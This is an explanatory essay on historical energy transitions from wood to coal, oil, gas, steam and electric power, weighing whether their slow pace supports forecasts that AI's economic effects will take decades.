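# Historical energy transitions as evidence that fundamental technological change takes decades

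## What an energy transition is, and the argument drawn from it

An energy transition is a change in a whole energy system, such as the change from firewood and muscle to coal and steam. The world has gone through several since about 1800, and each took decades. Coal overtook wood, oil and then natural gas took much of coal's share, and factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scientist at the University of Manitoba, concludes from this record that change on this scale is slow and that enthusiasm does little to speed it up. Other writers apply his conclusion to artificial intelligence (AI) and expect its effects on the economy to take decades too. Whether the energy record supports them depends on what changed slowly in the past and why.

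### Fuels, machines and systems

Historians of energy track both fuels and machines. They measure fuels as primary energy, which is energy in the form people take from nature (wood, coal, crude oil, gas, falling water), before anyone converts it into electricity or motion. The Congressional Research Service briefing *How Is Primary Energy Defined and Used?* (2024) traces it from coal to an LED lamp. A power station turns part of the coal's primary energy into electricity and loses the rest as waste heat, the wires lose some more, and the lamp turns a fraction of what remains into light. A household's electricity meter therefore shows much less energy than the power station used to supply that household.

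An energy source's share of primary energy depends partly on an accounting convention. Wind and hydroelectric plants burn no fuel, so statisticians have to decide how much primary energy to count for them. The US Energy Information Administration used to count the fuel that a fossil-fuelled plant would have burned to make the same electricity, but since 2023 it has counted only the electricity. For the same electricity generated in 2022, the switch cuts the combined share of hydroelectric, geothermal, solar and wind power from 9 percent to 4 percent of a total that excludes biomass.

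The machine side of an energy transition consists of prime movers, machines such as car engines that turn energy into motion. (Visualizing Energy's *What prime movers have generated the most electricity since 1900?* extends the term to solar panels, which make electricity directly.) In *The Limits of Energy Innovation* (Project Syndicate; also published in the Taipei Times, 2009), Smil suggests dividing history into eras by prime mover: human muscle for most of it, then draft animals, sails and water wheels, then James Watt's steam engine of the 1780s. The gasoline engine and the steam turbine followed in the 1880s, the diesel engine in the 1890s and working gas turbines in the 1930s.

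A new fuel and the machines that burn it depend on each other, so a delay in developing the machines or supplying the fuel holds back both. Smil (2020) observes in *Energy Transitions* that without steam engines and turbines, coal would have been little more than a better source of heat, and without jet engines, kerosene would have remained a lamp fuel.

That is why Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, reserve the word "transition" for a change in the system as a whole. A family that replaces its gas cooker with an electric one has made a substitution, while a country has gone through a transition when its cookers, furnaces, vehicles and power stations have changed, along with the pipes and wires that feed them. Smil defines a transition as the time from the introduction of a new energy source until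 it holds a substantial share of the market, a definition reproduced on Penn State's course page *Energy Transitions*. The two definitions mostly cover the same events, but Smil measures from when hardly anyone uses the new source, so every transition he counts includes a slow beginning.

Both definitions lead researchers to track market shares, but a fuel's share can fall while people burn more of it. The world burned record amounts of coal and oil in 2023, and more biomass than it did one or two centuries ago, according to the energy magazine New Energy World. Ted Nordhaus argues in the Breakthrough Journal that transitions are still real, because every advanced economy has for practical purposes stopped running on traditional biomass. Both claims can be true, since the first is about total world use and the second is about what rich countries depend on. The second matters more for a comparison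 with AI, where the question is when a society comes to depend on the new technology, though it may well keep using some of the old.

Diffusion is the spread of a single technology over time among the people who might use it. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) includes the example of air conditioning in the United States. Americans bought 43,000 window units in 1947 and a million in 1953. About 12 percent of people had air conditioning in 1960 and 36 percent in 1970, and by 2009 it was in 87 percent of single-family homes. Diffusion usually follows an S-curve. Adoption is slow while the product is expensive and unfamiliar, fast once it is cheap and the neighbours have one, and slow again when the remaining households don't want it or can't afford it. The standard formula for the curve is the logistic function, which researchers use to calculate turnover time,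 the number of years a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final share.

The measured speed of a transition also depends on whether one counts sales or everything in use. Grubler and colleagues give the example of catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. Once regulation required them, every new car had one within a year. But because drivers kept their old cars, it took ten years for converters to reach 80 percent of the cars on American roads and twenty to reach 98 percent. Economists call the yearly sales a flow and the cars on the road a stock. Even when a flow changes almost at once, the stock changes only as fast as people wear out or abandon what they already own.

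### The argument in four steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the inference from energy to AI runs as follows.

1. Past changes of energy system took decades.
2. The causes of the delay are general: they act on any technology that has to spread through a whole economy, and not only on fuels and engines.
3. AI is a change of the same kind.
4. So AI's system-wide effects will take decades.

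The argument is a forecast from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. Someone planning to renovate a kitchen may get a better estimate by asking the neighbours how long theirs took than by trusting the builder's schedule. But the neighbours' answer will mislead if the jobs are too different, for example if they knocked down walls and the new job is a coat of paint.

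The historical premise comes mainly from Smil. In a 2010 book that Sovacool quotes, he wrote that all energy transitions are "prolonged affairs that take decades to accomplish", and that larger systems take longer to replace. In *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, published in Scientific American in January 2014, he wrote that each widespread shift from one dominant fuel to another has taken 50 to 60 years. Sovacool counters with ten cases that took between 1 and 16 years, including efficient lighting in Swedish offices and nuclear power in France. Grubler and colleagues reply that these are mostly small markets, or places where a proven device replaced an older one with little disruption. The premise is therefore open to challenge if it covers all energy technologies, but much stronger if it is limited to large, whole systems. The narrower claim is enough here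 because the conclusion is also about system-wide effects.

Smil's global count is still a small sample, since it rests on only three fuels: coal, oil and gas. He grants in Scientific American that these three sequences do not dictate the pace of the next one, which a breakthrough in cheap nuclear power or electricity storage could hasten. The pace of something that isn't a fuel is even harder to infer from them. The argument therefore depends mostly on an explanation of why the past transitions were slow.

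Researchers give several reasons why some energy transitions are slow. Grubler and colleagues write that many technologies, infrastructures and institutions have to change together in these transitions. A long formative phase of trial and small-scale use usually precedes rapid growth, and they cite an average of 22 years for this phase across 16 energy technologies. The new equipment is also expensive, while its benefits often arrive late or go to people other than the buyer. Penn State adds the workers whose livelihoods depend on the old fuel, and habit, as with drivers who hesitate over a hybrid because they worry about the battery. Sovacool describes how tax codes, banks and even universities come to support an established system.

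Some of these causes aren't specific to energy. Professional training, regulation and distrust of unfamiliar machines could slow the spread of software through hospitals or courts just as they slowed new engines. Other causes come from capital intensity, the amount of money tied up in equipment and structures per unit of output. A launderette is more capital-intensive than babysitting because its owner has to buy a room full of machines before serving the first customer. Energy supply is an extreme case. In Scientific American, Smil put the value of the world's fossil-fuel infrastructure at no less than $20 trillion. He calculated that China alone had spent half a trillion dollars on new coal-fired power stations between 2001 and 2010, expecting them to run for at least 30 years, which gives their owners a strong reason to keep them running even if a better technology appears.

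These lists don't show how much each factor contributed to the delay, and the argument depends on that. The lesson would apply to AI fairly well if habit and institutions accounted for most of the delay, but if expensive plant and equipment did, it would apply only to the extent that AI needs them too.

People who treat AI as a change of the same kind usually argue that steam, electricity and AI are all general-purpose technologies. These are technologies that people use across most of the economy, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions. Electricity, for example, runs the refrigerator at home, the lathe in the workshop and the computer in the office. Grubler and colleagues make part of this connection when they say that the largest energy transitions often go with the spread of such technologies, and name steam engines and electricity.

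But the term "general-purpose technology" is loose. In *General Purpose Technologies*, a comparison of electricity and information technology in the United States, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) concede that most technologies have these properties to some degree, so a general-purpose technology differs from the rest only in how much of each it has. Belonging to the class also doesn't determine how fast a technology spreads, since steam, electricity and computers all belong to it and spread at different rates.

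Smil himself is strict about reference classes. People sometimes argue that the world could drop fossil fuels quickly because it swapped landlines for mobile phones in two or three decades. Smil (2024), in *Halfway Between Kyoto and 2050*, calls this a "category mistake": a telephone network is one part of a vastly more complex energy system, and its history is no guide to the whole. Fair enough, but the same test applies to anyone who reasons from energy to AI. They owe a reason for thinking that AI resembles the power grid more than it resembles the phone. (The phone is not an especially quick case either. Two or three decades is what Smil's opponents offer as an example of speed.)

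### Improvement, uptake and reorganisation

"How fast is AI changing things?" can refer to at least three processes, which can run at very different speeds. A technology improves when it gets better or cheaper. People adopt it when they buy and use it. The economy reorganises around it when firms and public bodies change how they work because of it. A hospital that installs scheduling software has adopted it, but has reorganised little if staff still keep the old paper diary alongside it.

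Jovanovic and Rousseau found that computers spread through American business more slowly than electric power had, even though the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity. They estimate that adoption of electricity stopped accelerating by about 1905, roughly a decade into the electricity era, while adoption of information technology kept accelerating from 1971 until about 1997. The comparison is rough, because they measure electricity by its share of factory horsepower and computers by their share of the capital stock. They also suggest that rapid improvement might slow adoption by giving buyers a reason to wait for much cheaper machines.

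The gasoline engine took four decades to gain wide acceptance in the United States, even though its fundamentals were already settled. According to Smil in Project Syndicate, its basic design has not changed since the 1880s. Americans did not widely accept it until the 1920s, and Europe and Japan came later.

Reorganisation tends to be the last stage of an energy transition. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the electric era to 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the power in the typical manufacturing industry. Growth in output per hour of work then fell, and picked up only after 1915, as factories gave machines their own motors and central power grids spread. A visible gain in productivity came more than twenty years after electricity arrived, though factories already had electric motors for much of that time.

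Historians of energy mostly measure uptake across the whole energy system. When they plot coal's share of the world's fuel, they use the coal burned each year as a proxy for the boilers, furnaces and locomotives that burned it. The share also reflects some reorganisation, since coal could not supply half the world's fuel until people had dug the mines, laid the railways and learned to run the engines. Fuel shares mostly omit how factories arranged their work once they had power. They also mostly omit improvements in the technology, since a chart of market shares looks the same whether engines doubled in efficiency or did not improve.

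Someone can therefore accept all four steps of the argument and still expect AI systems to improve very quickly. An impressive new model does not refute the argument. Refuting it would require showing that better AI also speeds up adoption and reorganisation, and the comparison between computers and electricity is a reason not to assume this.

The most direct objection to the argument is that energy systems change slowly because they consist of costly equipment built to last for decades, whereas a new AI model can reach millions of people through computers and networks they already have. If costly equipment was the main cause of delay, energy is the wrong reference class for AI, even if Smil describes its history well.

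## Fuel statistics from wood to coal, oil and gas

Smil's figure of 50 to 60 years for each change of dominant fuel comes from estimates of the world's fuel use since 1800. The numbers for coal, oil and gas come mainly from business and tax records, but those for firewood are mostly educated guesses. Because coal's share is calculated as a fraction of all fuel burned, an error in the firewood estimate also makes coal's share wrong.

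### How historians count fuel

Coal comes from a limited number of mines, whose owners keep accounts and pay taxes. The Cambridge historian Paul Warde (2019) notes in *Firewood consumption and energy transition* that Britain's mineral statistics begin in 1853, and that historians can use customs and commercial records to estimate coal supply back to the sixteenth century. Records of firewood are much thinner, because country people mostly cut their own and hardly anyone taxed it outside the towns. No country collected national figures on firewood before the twentieth century.

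Historians therefore model wood use from either supply or demand. They can multiply the area of woodland by a plausible yearly yield and add the wood from hedges and from trees that people regularly cut back for their branches. Or they can multiply the number of households by what each one probably burned. Either way, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. For Germany, the economist Hoffmann assumed that wood production stayed at 32 million cubic metres a year before 1888. Warde instead used the recorded yields of state forests and estimated that production grew by about half, from less than 25 million in about 1800 to 37.7 million in 1874.

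To compare wood with coal, historians then convert both to joules, the standard unit of energy. A stack of logs is partly air, so they first multiply its volume by 0.6 or 0.7 to get the volume of solid wood, then multiply that by the wood's energy content per cubic metre. National statistical offices have used values from 5.45 billion joules in Italy to nearly 9 billion in Sweden, so ten cubic metres of stacked logs equal about 1.2 tonnes of coal in Italy and nearly 2 tonnes in Sweden. Swedish wood may really be better fuel, but Warde can't tell how much of the gap is due to differences in measurement.

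Warde concludes that the American wood series, which goes back to 1630, probably overstates nineteenth-century use. The series comes from a 1942 report by two government researchers, Reynolds and Pierson, who did not explain how they calculated it. For the nineteenth century they had only one national estimate, for 1879, which a forester had compiled from letters of varying quality. Their figures imply that Americans burned four or five cords of wood per person (a cord is a stack of about 3.6 cubic metres), while evidence from Philadelphia around 1830 suggests about one. They also imply that people on the warm Gulf coast burned as much as people in Michigan.

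World totals have these problems and others. The long chart in Our World in Data's *Total energy supply* (2026) joins Smil's historical estimates to the Energy Institute's annual review, which covers only commercially traded fuels. *Traditional biomass* (2026), also from Our World in Data, covers firewood, charcoal, crop residues and dung separately. That series is also Smil's and stops in 2015. The website repeats the 2015 value for every later year, so comparisons of biomass use "today" with use a century ago generally rest on an estimate more than ten years old.

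Fuel statistics for this period need to include biomass, because traded fuels made up less than 5 percent of the energy people used outside their own bodies at the start of the nineteenth century, according to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000*. *World energy consumption 1800-2000* also compares its totals with those of other researchers. Three independent totals for 1950 agree to within about 3 percent. For the nineteenth century, it has only one other series to compare, and the two differ considerably in 1860. The statistics are therefore weakest for the period in which coal overtook wood.

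Gaps in the data can also make a change look more gradual than it was. The National Infrastructure Commission, a British advisory body, published a long energy series for the United Kingdom. Where records are missing, the series uses straight lines between known years, which hide any sudden change within the gap.

### The 5 percent clock

Smil measures how many years a fuel takes to rise from 5 percent of world supply to higher shares. According to his figures in Scientific American, coal reached 5 percent in about 1840, 25 percent by 1875 and 50 percent by 1900. Oil reached 5 percent in 1915 and rose almost as fast, taking 40 years to reach 25 percent compared with coal's 35. Natural gas reached 5 percent in about 1930 and rose more slowly.

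| Share of world fuel supply | Coal: years since 5 percent | Gas: years since 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 15 | 20 |
| 15 percent | 25 | 30 |
| 20 percent | 30 | 40 |
| 25 percent | 35 | 55 |
| 33 percent | 45 | not yet reached in 2014 |
| 40 percent | 55 | |
| 50 percent | 60 | |

Coal's share peaked at about 55 percent in the 1910s. Its turnover time covers the rise from a tenth of that peak, 5.5 percent, to nine tenths, about 50 percent, and is very close to the 60 years Smil measured. Gas had not peaked when Smil wrote, and had reached only a quarter of the market after 55 years, compared with half for coal after 60. Describing the transitions as taking "fifty to sixty years" therefore makes all three sound more alike than they were.

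Starting at 5 percent also leaves out the formative phase. In *Energy Myths and Realities*, Smil counts from first commercial production instead. Oil companies began selling in the 1860s, and oil then needed about 50 years to reach 10 percent of the market and another 30 to reach 25 percent. The earlier starting point adds roughly half a century to oil's transition. Anyone comparing a new technology with these figures has to decide whether it is at the stage oil had reached in 1865 or in 1915.

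The two accounts also disagree about dates. Oil reaches 25 percent in the 1940s in the book and in about 1955 in the magazine. Coal overtakes biomass in the late 1880s in the book, but in the magazine it only draws level with all other fuels in about 1900. An error of a decade or so barely weakens the claim that transitions take decades, but it is larger than the five-year difference between coal and oil, so little can be concluded from that difference.

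Poor data on firewood make the dates of coal's rise uncertain, but they give little reason to think it was quick. Between 1840 and 1900, coal went from one nineteenth of all other fuel to about the same amount, so the ratio doubled roughly every 14 years. If people burned half as much wood and straw throughout as Smil estimates, coal reached each share of fuel use about 14 years earlier, but it took about as long to get from one share to the next. If the estimates are instead too high mainly for the early years, as Warde suspects of the American ones, they make wood's decline look steeper and coal's rise look faster than they were.

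### Different countries, different centuries

Smil also dates when fossil fuels overtook wood in six countries: 1875 in France, 1885 in the United States, 1901 in Japan, 1930 in the Soviet Union, 1965 in China and the late 1970s in India, about a century after France. The American date should probably be earlier if Warde is right about the wood.

Combining all these national changes is enough to make the world average change slowly. If ten equal countries each changed fuel in 20 years but began ten years apart, the world would take 110 years. Some of the slowness in Smil's global sequences must come from such late starts, which depend more on when countries industrialised than on how long a society needs to change its fuel.

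England, however, was the first to start shifting from wood to coal and still took a very long time. Warde (2025), in *The rise of coal*, estimates that England's firewood supply grew by around 0.1 percent a year, while coal output grew by well over 1 percent and possibly by 3 percent in the early seventeenth century. By his figures, coal overtook firewood in the 1660s and 1670s. Coal use was two and a half times wood use by 1760 and about ten times by 1800. *The Path to Sustained Growth* puts coal output in the mid-nineteenth century at 270 times its level in the 1560s, when the population was less than a fifth as large.

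Other accounts put the English crossover earlier. *Energy transitions in Europe* (Kander, Malanima and Warde, 2008) dates it to the 1620s, and Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, which uses the historian Tony Wrigley's data, dates it to the early seventeenth century. Two estimates that Warde worked on therefore differ by about 40 years, even though England's records are unusually good. The two estimates agree on the pace. Kander and colleagues find that coal supplied over half of England's energy (counting food and animal fodder) by the early eighteenth century and took three centuries to pass 90 percent.

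Data from the economist Roger Fouquet in Visualizing Energy's *The price of household heating in England, 1300-2000* show that coal was about half the price of wood as households took it up in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Ships could bring coal from the north-east to London, where it took over the market between about 1570 and 1620. Away from navigable water, carting made coal too expensive, and Warde finds that people in such places went on burning wood until the canals came. In the meantime, coal's national share rose mostly because population and industry grew faster in the districts that already burned it, so a fuel's share can rise for a century without many households switching to it.

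London took about 50 years to switch from wood to coal, while England as a whole took about 300, with the same fuel and much the same fireplaces. This suggests that transport was the main thing slowing the switch, and that the switch to coal had no single duration even within one country.

### Why it took so long

Smil gives three main causes of delay. The first is the scale of supply. The world used about 450 exajoules of fossil energy in 2012 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), some 20 times as much as in the 1890s, when coal was overtaking wood. A new source has to supply a huge amount of energy before it makes a visible difference, and because total demand keeps rising, its share rises only if it grows faster than demand. But a richer world can also build more each year, so scale by itself needn't make later transitions slower than earlier ones.

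Smil thinks owners would not abandon the mines, pipelines and power stations they have already invested in, even if someone offered them renewable energy for free. Each new fuel also needs its own means of distribution and its own machines. Coal, oil and gas required different methods of extraction and transport and different engines and furnaces, so Smil finds it remarkable that they spread at a similar pace. He attributes this to investment, because building what a new fuel needs takes two or three generations, or 50 to 75 years.

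Kander and colleagues describe how such investments reinforce one another. Petrol cars led to roads, filling stations, pipelines and refineries suited to them, which put a car that ran on anything else at a disadvantage, however good it was. They call a cluster like this a development block. In their account, a new fuel spreads slowly until the parts of its block are in place, and then faster. Western Europe's switch to oil after the Second World War was very rapid by the standards of the coal era.

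The share data show when fuels rose and fell, but not why. Smil's list of causes is plausible, though he bases it on reasoning about what a fuel needs. Warde's study of firewood suggests that he overlooked cheap rural labour. In much of the countryside in Europe and North America, people kept burning wood until the 1940s or 1950s because their labour was cheap, especially in winter, when farms had little other work for them. Sunk investment in woodland had little to do with it. American farmers' diaries show them spending between 14 and 17 percent of their working days on firewood, and the household budgets of poor English labourers in the 1780s and 1790s often include no spending on fuel. Rural families gave up wood when better-paid work raised the value of their time, around when lorries began to bring oil and bottled gas to villages.

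That matters for the second step of the argument from energy to AI, the claim that the causes of delay are general. The need for refineries is specific to oil, but the habit of doing a job by hand while one's own time is worth little could delay the adoption of any machine whose main benefit is saving labour.

Smil's caution about generalising from three fuels may be too mild. Even three independent cases would be a small sample, and these three are related. Every percentage point that oil gained came from coal or another fuel, and oil and gas spread through the same economies, during the same wars and depressions. The three fuels therefore provide closer to one and a half independent cases than three for a universal transition time of 50 or 60 years.

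### Did the old fuels go away?

In *More and More and More*, the French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz objects to the idea of a series of energy transitions. He argues that people used new fuels in addition to old ones, and that the new fuels usually increased demand for the old. People now cut about 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year for fuel, three times as much as a century ago. In 2019 wood supplied twice as much of the world's energy as nuclear power. Ninety-five percent of all the coal ever mined came out of the ground after 1900, even though coal is thought of as the fuel of the nineteenth century. Fressoz also criticises Smil, who doubts that the world can leave fossil fuels quickly but still tells the history of energy as a series of transitions.

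Fressoz's best-known example is the pit prop, the timber that holds up the roof of a mine. In the CNRS News interview *The myth of energy transition* (2025), he says that British mines in the early twentieth century used between 3 and 4.5 million cubic metres of props a year. A century earlier, the British had burned about 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood. Construction timber needs about four times as much land as firewood because the trees take longer to grow. He concludes that Britain used six or seven times more forest to produce its energy in 1900 than it had 150 years earlier. Oil in turn increased the use of both coal and wood. Cars need steel, which is mostly made with coal, and chainsaws and diesel vehicles have made it far cheaper to cut down trees since the 1950s.

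Fressoz argues that historians missed this because they look at shares. Economic historians convert every fuel to joules to explain growth, and by that measure wood had become negligible in the industrial countries by 1900. *The Accumulation of Energies* (Bickhardt, 2025), a review of Fressoz's book, retells the book's account of where the share charts came from. In the 1970s the physicist Cesare Marchetti, working at a research institute near Vienna, replaced the usual stacked curves of total energy use with curves of relative shares. Coal keeps getting thicker on a stacked chart of world energy use, but it rises and then falls on a chart of shares.

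Pit props are convincing evidence that coal depended on forests, but not that wood survived as a fuel, because the props were not burned and British households had switched from logs to coal. This dependence did not last. *Another Energy Transition Is Possible*, a hostile review in Jacobin, notes that Fressoz himself reports that metal props, rock bolts and powered roof supports had largely replaced timber by the 1960s.

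His critics also make the more general point that there are many more people now. The Breakthrough Institute's *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?* says the world population has grown about eightfold since the start of the industrial revolution and fourfold since the start of the twentieth century. If the amount of wood burned tripled while the population quadrupled, the average person burns about a quarter less than a century ago. Most of the wood still burned is used by the rural poor, who have no alternative. People have given it up as they became richer, sometimes quickly. In China, 430 million people stopped cooking with traditional biomass between 2000 and 2020, and in India, traditional biomass fell from 42 to 12 percent of the country's energy between 1990 and 2020. Jacobin adds that the era of "more and more" may be one long burst of industrialisation and population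 growth, which will end.

Nafeez Ahmed, in *The Delusion of "No Energy Transition"*, objects that world totals hide regional declines. Emissions from household wood fuel in eastern Asia fell by 60 percent between 1990 and 2019, while wood use in sub-Saharan Africa nearly doubled. Electricity from coal has fallen by about two thirds in the United States since 2007 and by 68 percent in the European Union since 2003. Fressoz's global figures do obscure these declines in absolute quantity.

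Elsewhere, however, Ahmed makes the mistake Fressoz complains of. He describes the drop in coal's share of American energy, from 77 percent in 1910 to 28 percent in the 1950s, as an absolute decline. Coal use would have fallen only if total energy use grew by a factor of less than 2.75 over the period, and Ahmed cites only the shares.

National records of quantities give a better test, and they suggest that old fuels do decline, but late. England's firewood supply grew until the middle of the eighteenth century, about 80 years after coal overtook it by Warde's dates. German coal use began to rise sharply in the 1850s, but Germans cut more firewood every decade until the 1870s. They were still cutting 29 million cubic metres in 1914, and the amount collapsed only after 1945, to about 5 million by 1960. British oil use grew rapidly after the Second World War, but Kander and colleagues find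 no fall in the amount of coal burned until around 1970. American firewood use seems to have peaked in about 1870, before the 1885 crossover, but that peak comes from the doubtful series and may not be real.

Fressoz says in his preface that the absence of a past energy transition does not make one impossible, and in the interview he accepts that some technologies were replaced, such as steam engines by diesel engines in the 1920s and 1930s. He objects to treating history as proof that the world knows how to get rid of a fuel. His case is strong for climate policy, because warming depends on the tonnes of carbon emitted rather than on each fuel's share of the energy supply.

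### What rising quantities mean for the argument

Use of a fuel keeps rising whenever total energy use grows faster than the fuel's share shrinks. Coal's share of the world's energy fell from about 55 percent in the 1910s to roughly 25 percent today. Total demand grew about tenfold over the last century, according to New Energy World. By these figures, the world now burns four to five times as much coal as it did when coal's share peaked.

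Treating a falling share as the disappearance of the old technology therefore dates its replacement too early. In this respect, Fressoz's account makes past transitions look even slower than Smil's does. The energy record suggests that older ways of doing things will persist beside a new technology for more than 50 or 60 years, and perhaps indefinitely in a growing market.

This objection does not change the evidence for how fast the new source grew. Coal went from a twentieth of the world's fuel to half of it in 60 years, whether or not people burned more wood at the end than at the beginning. Coal's share even understates its growth, because total fuel use was also rising, and output had to rise much more than tenfold for the share to rise tenfold. Smil's sequences therefore remain evidence of how soon an economy comes to depend on a new technology, subject to the uncertainties about wood,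 starting points and late-starting countries.

Fuel totals can also hide a complete replacement. Electric light made the kerosene lamp obsolete, as Fressoz himself says in CNRS News. But by his account, car headlights alone used much more oil in the 2000s than the whole world did in 1900, when oil was used mainly for lamps. Oil statistics therefore don't show that the lamps were replaced. Tracking such changes requires counting the lamps, or the engines and motors, instead of the fuel.

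## Case histories of steam and electric power

Counts of engines go back to 1760 in Britain and 1869 in the United States. Historians can compare these counts with records of what the machines cost and what factory owners thought of them to look for causes of delay that a chart of fuel shares can't show. Steam and electric power both spread slowly, but largely for different reasons.

### Waiting for a better steam engine

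Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. The newsletter Roots of Progress (2024) imagines an astute observer of the time predicting that engines would power factories, ships and carriages and make horses obsolete. The prediction would have been correct but of little use to anyone alive then. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, steamships and locomotives took about a hundred to appear, and farmers were still ploughing with horses after two hundred.

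Newcomen's engine was useful mainly for pumping. It moved back and forth, but mills needed a turning motion, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water upstream to drive a water wheel. It also burned so much coal that it was economical only where fuel was cheap, above all at coal mines. James Watt patented a far more efficient engine in 1769, and he and others later gave it a smooth turning motion. Even Watt's engine was too heavy to drive a vehicle. Engineers could build smaller engines only after they learned to use steam at high pressure.

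Railways increased the demand for horses. Trains carried goods between towns but not from the station to the farm or the shop, so more rail freight meant more carting at both ends. The American agricultural census of 1860 recorded an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machinery damages the soil. Tractors spread only after engineers had developed the internal combustion engine.

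In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) compiles estimates of the power of Britain's steam engines and the cost of running one in a textile mill.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
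| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (in 1910) |

The costs are for a district with cheap coal, except the 1760 figure, which is for a Newcomen engine at a mine. Steam power cost the same in 1830 as in 1800. By 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent, it had only matched water power on cost, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. Over the next forty years, the cost of steam power fell by more than half and steam horsepower rose about thirteenfold.

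Most of the saving came from using less coal. A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, Watt's engine 12.5 pounds, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2. (Crafts writes "per year" instead of "per hour", which must be a slip.) Cornish tin mines adopted high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive in Cornwall. Textile mills had cheaper coal and no good reason to follow until a better boiler came on the market in the early 1840s.

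In the United States, steam became cheaper than water power in most places only in the 1850s, and it supplied more horsepower than water from the 1860s. American manufacturers as a whole thus switched to steam within about a decade of it becoming cheaper, so habit and institutions explain little of the delay.

### Steam's late effect on growth

Crafts estimates steam's contribution to British productivity by growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. Steam contributed because workers had more engine power and because each unit of that power became cheaper. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the saving of £3.9 by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives about £38 million, or 1.84 percent of Britain's GDP. Over forty years, this gain from cheaper power comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a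 year.

With railways included, steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 between 1830 and 1850, peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, and fell to 0.21 between 1870 and 1910. Crafts first put the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years, then at about a hundred in the version published a year later (Crafts 2004). Both estimates are reasonable, since the peak period began 81 years after Watt's patent and ended 101 years after it. Counting from Newcomen's engine would add almost sixty years.

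Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?* for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, restates the finding and explains it mainly by the small share of the economy held by the industries that used steam early on. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles had almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services had hardly any.

Growth accounting leaves out some of steam's indirect benefits. The Corliss engine, which first came to Britain in 1861, delivered power more evenly and may have encouraged factories to grow larger and cluster together. Crafts thinks counting such effects would strengthen the case for a late peak, because they were negligible before 1850. The method also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since people would have invested the money in something else.

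Railways account for 0.26 of the 0.38 points at the peak, and they suggest that costly equipment does not always make a technology slow. They were the most capital-intensive use of steam and also the quickest to affect the economy. The first major line opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had its main trunk routes and about 7,000 miles of railway, roughly a third of the eventual network, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30 percent of a year's GDP. Smil's estimate that it takes 50 to 75 years to build what a new fuel needs looks too long for this case. Once the locomotive worked and investors expected to profit from it, they paid for this large stock of long-lived equipment in about 25 years.

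Recent work by Hornbeck and colleagues, cited in Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), finds that money already invested in water power and other costs of switching slowed the change to steam. Reorganising the factory can explain little of the delay, because a mill that replaced its water wheel with a steam engine could keep the rest of its machinery where it was. Steam spread slowly mainly because for more than a century the engines were too inefficient or too heavy for most work.

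### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

Electric power is the better test of whether reorganisation causes delay, because factories could use it with or without changing their layout. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) uses what American engineers and manufacturers wrote at the time to reconstruct the change.

In a typical factory before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel turned a line shaft, an iron or steel rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the building. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. All the shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and belts, which workers had to oil and tighten.

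Factories probably first used electric motors in 1883. Initially, owners simply replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but its weaving floor was unchanged.

Electric motors were a cheap source of power for small workshops. A lecturer in 1891, quoted in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, calculated that five horsepower of electricity cost no more than the wages of the man who would otherwise tend the steam engine. Big factories had little to gain because large steam engines burned much less coal for the same power than small ones. Wengenroth (1993) similarly argues in *How They Won the Market* that where steam was already established, electricity could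 hardly compete on energy costs and had to offer something that steam could not easily provide.

From the early 1890s, some owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting. Managers could switch off a department that had no work, or put departments in separate wings that a single line shaft could not easily have reached. They could also close the holes in floors and walls through which belts had run and fires had spread, so many paid less for fire insurance.

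Electric motors usually saved 20 to 25 percent on coal, but fuel for power was only between half a percent and 3 percent of the cost of making a product. The saving therefore reduced total costs by less than one percent, and an owner whose steam engine still ran well could reasonably keep using it.

The last step was to fit a motor to each machine and take the shafts down, which engineers called unit drive. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its machine's maximum demand, while a shared motor only had to meet the average demand of its group. By 1904, however, most observers expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large tools.

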